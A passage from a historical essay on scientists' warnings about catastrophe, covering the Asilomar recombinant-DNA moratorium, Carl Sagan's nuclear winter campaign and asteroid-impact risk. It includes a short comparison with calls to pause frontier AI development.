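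*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a 1974 letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The letter also urged caution in putting animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

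Only Watson among the eleven signatories had a Nobel Prize at the time. Berg, David Baltimore and Daniel Nathans won theirs between 1975 and 1980, so the letter looks more like an appeal by laureates now than it did then. The signatories had standing mainly because they were leaders in the field.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists whom Berg had chosen, about 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Baltimore told the participants that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

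The scientists struggled to agree because each group of specialists feared that outsiders would restrict its work. On the second day Watson called for an end to the moratorium he had helped to start, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge championed the most useful idea, biological containment. Besides trying to keep dangerous bacteria in the laboratory, researchers could breed strains that would die outside it. They could then resume work without first settling how dangerous it was.

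On the third evening at Asilomar, a panel of lawyers described the risks scientists might face from negligence suits and labour regulators. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Berg's committee worked through the night on a draft, and the next day all but four or five participants voted for it. Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg were among the dissenters. Personal fame did not decide the outcome, since Watson and Lederberg were already Nobel laureates and none of the organisers were.

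The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), let most work resume as long as containment matched the estimated risk. It called for precautions that were strictest at the beginning and changed with the evidence. Researchers could insert tumour-virus DNA into bacteria, much as Berg had planned, but only in a moderate-risk laboratory and with strains that grew poorly outside it. The statement deferred work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, and with cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

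A new NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the conference. Such a direct link between scientists' recommendations and a government agency's actions is rare. The full guidelines, issued in June 1976, assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes these levels.

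| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure, so that air leaks into the laboratory and not out of it |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain of E. coli, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
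| EK2 | An altered K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals |

### How the rules came to be relaxed

Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the possibility of the E. coli strain K-12 turning into a bacterium that causes epidemics was not a serious hazard. NIH kept its rules largely intact until January 1979, when revised guidelines eased the requirements for E. coli and gave universities more responsibility for enforcement. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* finds that three decades of such research had not accidentally produced any new epidemic pathogens.

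The precautions cannot explain this record, because nothing happened even after NIH relaxed them and the number of experiments grew enormously. The risk from the common experiments with E. coli must have been very small all along.

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be prudent without data. In 2015 he said that the committee's members had privately believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though none of them could say that the risk was zero. So the letter was weaker evidence of danger than it must have seemed to a newspaper reader in 1974, because the scientists were saying only that they could not rule out a disaster, not that they expected one. The letter may still have been good advice, since the pause lasted only about seven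 months and covered a narrow set of experiments.

### Why biologists obeyed

The National Library of Medicine reports that scientists observed the moratorium universally, although many of them had protested against it. One reason is that the signatories were giving up their own experiments, which made their warning more credible. The four who had not been at the MIT meeting, Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, were among the field's most active researchers, and the letter cited their recent work as examples of what the technique could do. Berg gave up less, because he had already abandoned the tumour-virus experiment and the letter stopped his competitors from doing it first.

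The field was also tiny, with only a handful of laboratories in the world able to do this research in 1975 (Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Their scientists exchanged enzymes and plasmids and met at the same conferences, so anyone who broke the halt would have struggled to publish the results without being found out. The halt also had an expected end, because the letter had promised a meeting within months.

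Funding mattered more once the pause was over. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold funds from anyone who ignored its guidelines. Scientists were also used to its committees because their grants already depended on them. Federal agencies got the few private laboratories to comply. But compliance was not perfect. Yi describes commercially driven races to clone genes after Asilomar, in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules while working on insulin.

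### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists had hoped to settle the matter among themselves, but their warning helped to start a public debate. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had feared such a debate would place "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory led to heated city council hearings in the summer of 1976. The council obtained a moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments while a panel of residents, most without scientific training, studied the question for several months. The panel recommended allowing the work with some safeguards beyond the NIH rules, and the council adopted these in a city ordinance in February 1977. A local biohazards committee inspected laboratories and reviewed proposed experiments.

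Elsewhere, activists campaigned in Ann Arbor, home of the University of Michigan, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to delay research until NIH completed an environmental impact statement. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff had drafted the first and mildest, mainly to override local rules, but more ambitious bills soon replaced it. None became law, because some members wanted strict penalties while others trusted the scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local government. Fredrickson estimated that he spent a third to a half of his working hours on the controversy from 1976 to 1978.

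Given time and access to experts, the Cambridge residents reached much the same conclusion as the biologists, which weakens the case of the scientists who wanted to keep the public out. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that regulation helped the biotechnology industry operate around Boston, which now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

### The dispute over self-regulation

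The main criticism of Asilomar is that its organisers defined the problem as laboratory safety, which left biologists as the only people qualified to solve it. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation and a longer moratorium. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers on the panel, recalled in a Michigan Public interview (2025) that worries about danger had prompted the meeting, but most of those present were more excited about the research.

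Susan Wright, a historian of the controversy, argues in an email published in Biosafety Now's *spineless again* that the organisers deliberately excluded questions about military, industrial and medical uses. She says they had to because the meeting existed to support an earlier decision to have NIH develop voluntary controls. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected at the time that NIH had a conflict of interest, because it would be regulating research it also funded.

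The failure to discuss military uses at Asilomar looks worse in hindsight. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. The organisers had some excuse, because a treaty banning such weapons was about to come into force. A debate in front of Soviet delegates would probably not have ended the programme, but it might have made the other biologists more alert to deliberate misuse.

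The silence about money is harder to excuse. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Cobb reports that Berg was horrified to discover this a few weeks before the conference, and that if it had become public, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich. The scientists were asking the public to trust their judgment, and the patent was plainly relevant to that decision.

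In defence of Asilomar, Fredrickson argues that it should be judged by what people knew in 1975. The biologists had called the meeting to decide which experiments were safe enough to resume, and that task alone nearly overwhelmed them. The guidelines that followed were easier to revise than a law, which proved useful when the evidence changed. NIH opened its advisory committee's deliberations to the public, and added lay members after the health secretary requested them in 1978. Fredrickson had feared that laypeople would not understand the technicalities, but he came to think the lay members had calmed the dispute.

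This is a good defence of a narrow agenda for a four-day meeting, but a much weaker defence of excluding outsiders from the decisions that followed, especially since Fredrickson himself changed his mind about them.

The fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar reopened the argument about its legacy. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, contends that its real legacy is the habit of scientific self-regulation, which may win public acquiescence for a while but has eventually produced "reactive distrust". The historian Luis Campos, who helped organise an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, said that some people admire the original as responsible self-government, while others think it disrupted research needlessly.

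The 2025 meeting tried to correct the old exclusions. Its 300 participants included social scientists, artists, activists and Indigenous representatives, and they discussed subjects from biological weapons to mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of attendees. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 had committed themselves to a course of action, which NIH could turn into rules for everyone. The signatories of the entreaties ask other people to act but commit themselves to nothing. Wider participation made the discussion more representative but made a single enforceable agreement much harder to reach.

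### Asilomar as a model for AI

Asilomar appeals to people worried about AI, and AI researchers met at the same conference centre in 2017 to draw up their own principles. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other prominent scientists signed a public letter asking for a moratorium on the most advanced AI development, but AI Impacts found that no halt followed.

The difference comes mainly from who controls the work. Berg's co-signatories could stop many of the relevant experiments because they ran them themselves, whereas Bengio and Russell were university professors asking companies to stop. Those companies compete for customers and investors, and no single funder can cut them all off as NIH could with the biologists. Scientific uncertainty can't explain the difference, because the biologists had no reliable way to calculate their risk either. Nor can the number of laboratories, because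 only a few frontier AI companies, those that train the most capable models of their time, would have to agree to a pause.

Cobb argues that a technology should be debated before it is commercialized, and that it is too late to do this for AI. The history of recombinant DNA supports him. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, a year after the Asilomar conference, and the known breach of the rules happened during the race to clone insulin. If the conference had taken place five years later, its participants would have had much more to lose by agreeing.

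Containment is also harder for AI. Biologists could weaken a strain of E. coli, measure how many bacteria survived, and rely on the result whenever they used that strain again. An AI company that tests one model learns less about the next, which may have abilities the first lacked. Biologists could also get the knowledge they wanted while keeping their bacteria in the lab, whereas AI companies make money by letting other people use their models.

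Parts of the precedent could still be useful. The biologists named particular experiments, stopped doing them, set a date for reconsidering, and had a public agency ready to adopt the result. AI companies could copy each of these steps if they agreed among themselves and a government was ready to enforce the terms. Chargaff objected that NIH had a conflict of interest because it funded the research it regulated. His objection would apply more strongly to AI companies writing their own safety rules, because they would also profit from lenient ones.

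## Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to chill the Earth for months and ruin harvests far from the fighting. The American astronomer Carl Sagan brought it to the public in October 1983. By then his television series *Cosmos* had become the most-watched science programme in history, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Johnny Carson was already parodying him on *The Tonight Show*.

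Unlike the biologists, who could test their bacteria in a laboratory, researchers studying nuclear winter cannot run a trial nuclear war, "at least not more than once", as Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The case for nuclear winter therefore rests on computer models and loose analogies such as volcanic eruptions and forest fires.

### From fires to famine

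*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, breaks the physics into a sequence of steps. The sequence below adds the harvest as the last step.

1. **Fire.** The flash from each explosion ignites whatever will burn, sometimes kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and fuel tanks.
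2. **Soot.** Oil, plastics and asphalt give off thick black smoke that absorbs sunlight. Wood gives off less.
3. **Lofting.** Hot air carries the smoke upwards, and sunlight then warms the soot and may lift it further.
4. **Darkness.** Winds spread the soot around the hemisphere within a week or two, and less sunlight reaches the ground.
5. **Cooling.** Land cools within days. Oceans hold far more heat, so they cool slowly and keep the coasts milder.
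6. **Crop failure.** Plants freeze, or get too little light and warmth to ripen.

The smoke's effect on climate depends heavily on how high it rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere in days or weeks, but the stratosphere, which starts roughly ten kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Smoke is most likely to get that high from a firestorm, a fire so intense that it pulls in wind from every side and sends up a single tall column.

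Surprisingly little cooling could cause crops to fail. Sagan points out that the eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C, yet brought hard freezes to Europe and America the following year. He estimates that a 1°C cooling would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that 12–15°C would eliminate wheat and corn in the United States. People in countries that import most of their food could starve even if no bombs fell there.

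### The papers of 1982 and 1983

The hypothesis grew out of a study of the ozone layer. Ambio, the environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, had asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about nuclear war's effect on ozone. He and John Birks of the University of Colorado also studied the fires a war would start. According to *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, their 1982 paper was the first attempt to quantify the smoke from burning forests and cities. They concluded that the smoke could darken much of the northern hemisphere for weeks, but did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

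*Nuclear winter*, published in Science on 23 December 1983, supplied that number. Its five authors were Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, and the paper soon became known by their initials, TTAPS. Several of them had studied dust storms on Mars, and they adapted models built for volcanic eruptions. *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*, a news report of the time in Physics Today, credits Crutzen and Birks with the idea about smoke and Turco with the phrase "nuclear winter".

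The TTAPS authors tried several dozen imaginary wars. Sagan's essay sets out five of them. ("Severe" means that the authors chose pessimistic but plausible values for uncertain quantities such as the amount of dust.)

| Imaginary war | Yield in megatons | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% |
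| City centres only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Military targets only, severe | 5,000 | 700 | 0% |
| Military targets and cities, severe | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% |

In the baseline war, temperatures in the interiors of the northern continents fell to about −20°C after a month and stayed below normal for most of a year. Surprisingly, northern summer temperatures also fell below freezing for months in the third case, which used less than 1% of the world's strategic arsenal.

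The smoke estimate behind these results is a simple product:

smoke = area burned × fuel per unit of area × fraction of the fuel that becomes smoke

For the baseline, the authors assumed that 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burned, with 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre and 1.1% of it turning to smoke, for a total of 13 million tonnes of smoke. They also assumed that 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burned, with 1.5 grams per square centimetre and 3.6% turning to smoke, which added 124 million tonnes. The combined 137 million tonnes is above the level of about 100 million at which Sagan expected severe effects to begin. But if the area burned, the fuel per square centimetre and the share turning to smoke were each half as large, the total would be only 17 million tonnes. The result for the famous 100-megaton war also depended heavily on such assumptions. In that case, the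 authors assumed that 3.3% of the burned material in city centres became smoke, three times the baseline figure.

Science published a companion paper on biology by Paul Ehrlich and 19 others, again including Sagan. *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983) concludes that human extinction "cannot be excluded". This put nuclear winter among existential risks, though the phrase gives no probability and would apply to almost any poorly understood disaster.

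### Sagan's campaign

Sagan was not one of the main scientific contributors to TTAPS, according to the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors. His colleagues needed him for protection, because Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration. Pollack telephoned Sagan, who persuaded the director to drop his objections. *Weekend Read Documents from the Origin of Nuclear Winter Theory* (2022), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, also reports pressure on the NASA scientists not to present their work. This is fairly direct evidence that Sagan's standing mattered, since without him the paper might have come out later or under fewer names.

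Sagan and his co-authors circulated a long draft in March 1983, and almost 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April. The public learned of them on Sunday 30 October, when Parade, a newspaper supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans, ran an article by Sagan under the cover line "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?" A public conference in Washington opened the following day. The paper appeared in Science nearly eight weeks later.

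In his Parade article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) used arithmetic that anyone could follow. The superpowers had enough explosive power for a million Hiroshimas, but the world had fewer than 3,000 cities with 100,000 or more people. The timing also helped. Reason magazine's account of the publicity, *Nuclear Winter* (1985), quotes one of the conference's promoters, who thought that reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada needed something else to write about.

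Many scientists resented Sagan for publicising the work before it was published. They had a point, because for two months only people who had seen the draft could check the calculations. But the work had already received a tougher review at the April meeting than most papers get.

The Foreign Affairs essay went further than the science. Sagan wrote it while the Science paper was still in press. The people he thanked for discussing or reviewing it included two former defence officials, Robert McNamara and Paul Warnke, and the physicist Edward Teller, who became his main opponent. Sagan proposed "a very rough threshold" for climatic catastrophe, at a few hundred explosions over cities or 2,000 to 3,000 large ones at ground level. He argued that the superpowers, which had close to 50,000 weapons between them, should cut their arsenals below it.

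Most of the scientists GAO consulted, including some sympathetic to the hypothesis, rejected a threshold based on the number of weapons. They said that if a threshold existed, it would be an amount of smoke, and the smoke from a given bomb depends on the target, the weather and the season. Sagan had given the smoke figure in a footnote, but his policy proposal needed a number of warheads because governments can't negotiate a treaty about smoke.

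### What governments did

American research on the problem had begun before the Parade article. Crutzen and Birks, whom hardly any newspaper reader had heard of, had put the question on the research agenda with a single journal article. Their paper prompted a congressional hearing in September 1982. A National Academy of Sciences panel had already discussed smoke that April and recommended a full study, which the Pentagon agreed to fund in 1983. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory finished their own study in August 1983.

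After Sagan's campaign, Pentagon spending on nuclear winter rose from $400,000 in the 1983 fiscal year to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. Spending across all agencies rose from about $3.5 million in 1985 to $5.5 million in 1986, under a plan that the president's science adviser had requested. Congress held further hearings in 1984 and 1985, and ordered the secretary of defence to report on what the findings meant for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence.

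The secretary, Caspar Weinberger, replied with a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He accepted that severe cooling was possible but said that nobody could predict its size even roughly. He concluded that existing policy was sound, arguing that more accurate weapons with smaller yields, arms negotiations and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, would all make a climatic disaster less likely. He acknowledged that these policies predated the research, so by his own account nuclear winter had changed none of them. Congress was dissatisfied and told him to report again the next year.

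An official on the staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told GAO more bluntly that the Joint Chiefs had issued no new guidance in response to nuclear winter and planned none, and that target planners counted only blast damage. A separate study for the Pentagon raised questions about nuclear winter's effects on targeting and civil defence, but the Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* notes that the study did not represent official policy.

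The administration mainly argued that policy should wait until the science was firmer, which one White House science official expected to take four to six years. This was less persuasive because the existing plans were not neutral about the effects of smoke. A planner who counts only blast in effect assumes that smoke will do no harm, and the Academy's panel had just found such harm to be a "clear possibility".

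### Soviet science and Gorbachev's tribute

Sagan thanked Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations" of a climatic catastrophe. Independent confirmation would have been valuable, since Soviet scientists had different data and answered to a different government. But Weinberger reported that the best-known Soviet study used an obsolete American climate model and took its smoke estimates from other people's worst cases. The Pentagon had obvious reasons to belittle Soviet work, though GAO found that many American scientists also thought it had added little.

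The Soviet government said publicly that science had proved nuclear winter, and used this claim to argue that the United States should accept Soviet arms proposals. Soviet leaders' private beliefs are much less clear. An American intelligence assessment, The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, states that their personal views "are not known". At a congressional hearing in 1984, the political scientist Leon Goure testified that there was no public sign of change in Soviet military doctrine or civil defence.

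At a 1988 meeting with Reagan, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power in March 1985, named Sagan as a major influence on ending proliferation, according to Smithsonian magazine. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

These statements are decent evidence that Gorbachev knew the argument and found it congenial, but much weaker evidence that it changed what he did. He had economic and political reasons to want fewer weapons, and quoting a famous American to an American president was good diplomacy. His foreign minister similarly praised Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto.

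The history of the arsenals also offers little support for the claim. By Weinberger's figures, the United States had already cut its number of weapons by about 30% and their total yield by nearly three quarters over the previous two decades, mostly because more accurate missiles need smaller warheads. In 1986, GAO found little evidence that nuclear winter had helped restart arms talks. The deepest cuts came with the end of the Cold War, which would have produced large reductions anyway. Scouras and colleagues conclude that there is "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter significantly affected arms reductions in the later 1980s.

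### Winter or autumn

The TTAPS model was one-dimensional, meaning it simulated a single vertical column of air and treated the result as an average for the whole hemisphere. The planet in the model was either all land or all ocean, so warm seas could not heat the continents. The model had no seasons, and its smoke covered the hemisphere from the start instead of spreading in patches. Most of these simplifications made the cooling look faster and deeper than it would be.

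The authors admitted this in print. Sagan estimated that a full three-dimensional calculation might reduce the temperature drop by about 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He also named errors in the other direction. The model assumed that rain would remove soot from the whole lower atmosphere, though the upper part may be very dry, and it ignored how hot soot clouds would stabilise the air and keep themselves aloft.

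The Livermore study of August 1983 deserves more attention than it got. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a repost of a National Security Archive article, describes how the laboratory's scientists modelled a war of 5,300 megatons. They found that sunlight at the surface could fall by 90% or more, and that northern land would cool by 5–10°C on average, though cooling in continental areas could reach 30°C. They judged these results to be in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. Their agreement carried extra weight because a weapons laboratory had no interest in making nuclear weapons look unusable.

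The Livermore check was only partly independent, because the scientists there also assumed that the atmosphere would move and clean itself as it normally does, which they conceded was "clearly not valid". The National Academy's study of December 1984, which found severe effects plausible, took the TTAPS analysis as its starting point. Sagan could fairly say that half a dozen calculations agreed with his, but they shared some of the same weak assumptions.

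Teller, who had founded the Livermore laboratory and was promoting the missile shield, looked for ways to refute the hypothesis. He criticised it in the journal Nature, with help from Livermore staff, but conceded that the possibility "has not been excluded". Other critics challenged the inputs. In a study for the Pentagon, two researchers examined each of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities and estimated that wildfires there would make between 30 and nearly 300 times less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, depending on the month. In *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, Turco (1986) included the much lower fuel estimates for rural targets in his own review of the evidence. These estimates did not affect the smoke expected from cities, which was the larger worry.

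The best-known challenge came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research. They accepted the basic physics and had helped build the three-dimensional models that TTAPS lacked. Their models included oceans, seasons and patchy smoke, and showed milder and shorter cooling. In 1986 they argued in Foreign Affairs, where Sagan had made his policy case, that the apocalyptic version of the hypothesis had become very improbable. People began to call the milder outcome "nuclear autumn".

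Thompson and Schneider did not believe that the danger had gone away, as that phrase suggested. Crops fail long before the ground freezes, and Sagan estimated that a summer about 12°C colder than usual would wipe out American grain. Thompson and Schneider's results did undermine the claims about human extinction and a sharp threshold, but the risk of mass famine remained. Better models in the early 1990s still predicted average cooling over land of 10–20°C after a large war. Turco's label had made the famine risk harder to see because it drew attention to whether there would be a winter, rather than to the more important question of whether crops would survive.

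### Did Sagan's fame help?

Crutzen and Birks published about the same danger some eighteen months before Sagan did, so comparing the two warnings is close to a test of what fame adds. The little-known pair drew the attention of specialists, a congressional committee and a weapons laboratory. Sagan reached more than 10 million households, debated nuclear winter before Congress and was invited by Pope John Paul II to discuss it. The comparison is imperfect, because the 1983 paper also included a temperature estimate and a memorable name. Still, it suggests that researchers and funders would have taken up the problem without Sagan, but that the public and most politicians would probably have heard much less about it.

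Sagan's prominence also led people to judge the hypothesis by what they thought of him. Four other scientists had signed the paper, but the public tended to associate it with him alone. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley Jr. called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". Sagan was already a critic of the arms race and had helped write the passage on nuclear weapons in President Carter's farewell address. Scouras and colleagues note that some people saw nuclear winter as just another of his tools of persuasion. The Livermore scientists, who were not on television, would have been more convincing to a sceptical conservative.

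Any spokesman for nuclear winter would have faced some of this hostility. If even a modest nuclear war could ruin both sides, a missile shield that let some warheads through was much less attractive, and its supporters were heavily committed to it. In 1984 a group of physicists and astronomers who backed the shield founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to balance critical coverage. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that the shield's lobby set out to discredit Sagan first and then science in general. Sagan's fame made him an easier target than a committee would have been.

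In early 1991, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke made days as dark as night around the Persian Gulf and cooled the region by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere and the Asian harvests were unharmed. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

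The failure showed that a vast quantity of black smoke can stay low and wash out of the air. It was weaker evidence about burning cities, because fires at scattered oil wells do not merge into a firestorm. But people who had learned about nuclear winter from Sagan could hardly be expected to make that distinction.

doc.surf's *Nuclear winter*, an encyclopedia entry, links the failed forecast to the lack of new papers over the following decade. The dates fit poorly. By the count of Scouras and colleagues, publications had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, and a few more appeared in the early 1990s before research all but stopped in 1994. The end of the Cold War is a better explanation, because it removed the war that everyone had been modelling. Kuwait probably hurt Sagan's reputation more than it hurt the research.

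### The revival

Research resumed in 2007, eleven years after Sagan's death, when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that the smoke could cool the world by about 1.25°C for years and cut rainfall by 10%. The same kind of model showed a large war between the United States and Russia causing 7–8°C of cooling, also for years. The peak cooling is smaller than in the 1983 figures, but it lasts much longer, so it would destroy several harvests in a row.

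Two American weapons laboratories then studied the India–Pakistan war and disagreed. In 2018 a Los Alamos team found no nuclear winter, though it simulated the same war with the same climate model as an earlier study that had found severe cooling. The Los Alamos team and the earlier study's team differed over how much fuel the cities held and whether a firestorm would form, which affect how high the soot rises. Robock and Toon objected that the fire Los Alamos had simulated was not typical of a dense South Asian city. In 2020 a Livermore study found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the earlier study.

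No scientist as famous as Sagan has led this revival, and governments have given it far less attention. Foundations and disarmament groups have provided much of the money. Congress has held no hearings on the newer studies, although it ordered a review from the National Academies in the defence authorisation act for 2021.

The result, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), surveys what scientists know and contains no new climate calculations. It proposes four wars for future studies to model, with one, 150, 400 and 2,000 nuclear explosions, and criticises older work for assuming tens of thousands of large warheads or the use of entire arsenals. The committee declined to say how much cooling the four wars would cause.

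The committee found the most uncertainty in the first and last steps of the analysis. Researchers have poor data on how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, and how much of the smoke would be black carbon. They also cannot predict how farmers, markets and governments would respond to a sudden cold spell. The climate physics in between is better understood, though errors in the smoke estimate affect all of the climate results. The committee recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. This would expose shared assumptions like those that made the agreement of the 1980s look stronger than it was.

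The committee's remit excluded radioactive fallout. A United Nations panel will cover fallout along with climate, farming and public health. The General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create the 21-member panel, which is due to report in 2027.

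## Astronomers and asteroid impacts

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in several hundred thousand years, so nobody has recorded such an impact. Researchers can still estimate the danger much better than they can estimate the danger from nuclear winter, because they can count the craters on the Moon and the asteroids whose orbits cross the Earth's. In the early 1980s hardly anyone outside planetary science had heard of the danger from asteroids. By the 2020s NASA was spending about $200 million a year on a programme to find and deflect them, according to The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*.

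### The Alvarez hypothesis

In 1973 Harold Urey, the Nobel laureate in chemistry who had campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, suggested that large impacts might explain mass extinctions. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, recounts that other scientists ignored the idea, as they had ignored similar remarks by less famous researchers. (Chapman is an astronomer who took part in many of the events he describes.)

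Seven years later another laureate, the physicist Luis Alvarez, made the same suggestion and supported it with measurements. In *Extraterrestrial cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary extinction* (1980), he, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported that iridium in rocks from Italy, Denmark and New Zealand rose to between 20 and 160 times its normal level at exactly the point where the dinosaurs disappear. Because iridium is about ten thousand times as common in meteorites as in the Earth's crust, the team inferred that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had struck the Earth.

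Despite his prize, Alvarez met with scepticism, as Urey had. The palaeontologist Michael Benton, quoted in Discover's *The Day Everything Died*, says that most geologists and palaeontologists responded with "instant ridicule and derision". They came to accept his hypothesis over the following decade as evidence accumulated, especially after a 1991 paper identified the Chicxulub crater in Mexico as the impact site.

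The 1980 paper was about an extinction 65 million years ago, and other people turned it into a warning. Chapman found no evidence that it inspired NASA's first workshop on the modern danger, held at Snowmass, Colorado, in 1981. The idea for the workshop came from a retreat of NASA's outside advisers. The geologist Eugene Shoemaker, who chaired the workshop, was too busy to finish its report, so it was never published. Even in 1988, the organisers of a conference on the Alvarez hypothesis at first rejected a submission by Chapman and the NASA astronomer David Morrison about present-day impacts, because they worried that it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs.

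### Spaceguard

Chapman and Morrison had more success with Congress. In 1989 they published a popular book, *Cosmic Catastrophes*. That same year a small asteroid passed close to the Earth, and an exaggerated NASA press release helped it make headlines. Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members. One of them, Terry Dawson, worked for George Brown of the House science committee and kept the committee's attention on the subject for years. The professional society of aerospace engineers also lobbied. In September 1990 the committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect them. The paper on the Chicxulub crater came out later, so the crater cannot have prompted the request.

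Morrison chaired the first study, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), which took its name from a project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. It proposed building six telescopes for $50 million and running them for $10 million a year. At the existing rate, astronomers would have needed several centuries to find nearly all the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. The new telescopes would find 90% of those wider than 1 km in 25 years. An asteroid on a collision course would typically pass fairly close to the Earth hundreds of times before hitting it, so an early search would probably give decades of warning.

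### How a rare impact can kill thousands of people a year

Chapman and Morrison set out the risk in the journal Nature in early 1994. Their argument multiplies a very small probability by a very large number of deaths. In the same year Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid 1.5 km wide would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Suppose that one hits every 500,000 years on average:

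expected deaths per year = 1,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 2,000

This comes to a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying in an impact over a 70-year life for each of the 5.6 billion people then alive. Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* reported Chapman and Morrison's conclusion that a person was as likely to die this way as in an aeroplane crash.

The toll is zero in nearly every year, so the average does not describe any actual year. It also depends heavily on both inputs. Chapman's history gives an average of hundreds of deaths a year, and Morrison (2008) wrote that risk estimates had fallen to a half or a third of those he and Chapman published in 1994. Chapman thought the search was worth paying for, but said that many other hazards deserved more urgent attention.

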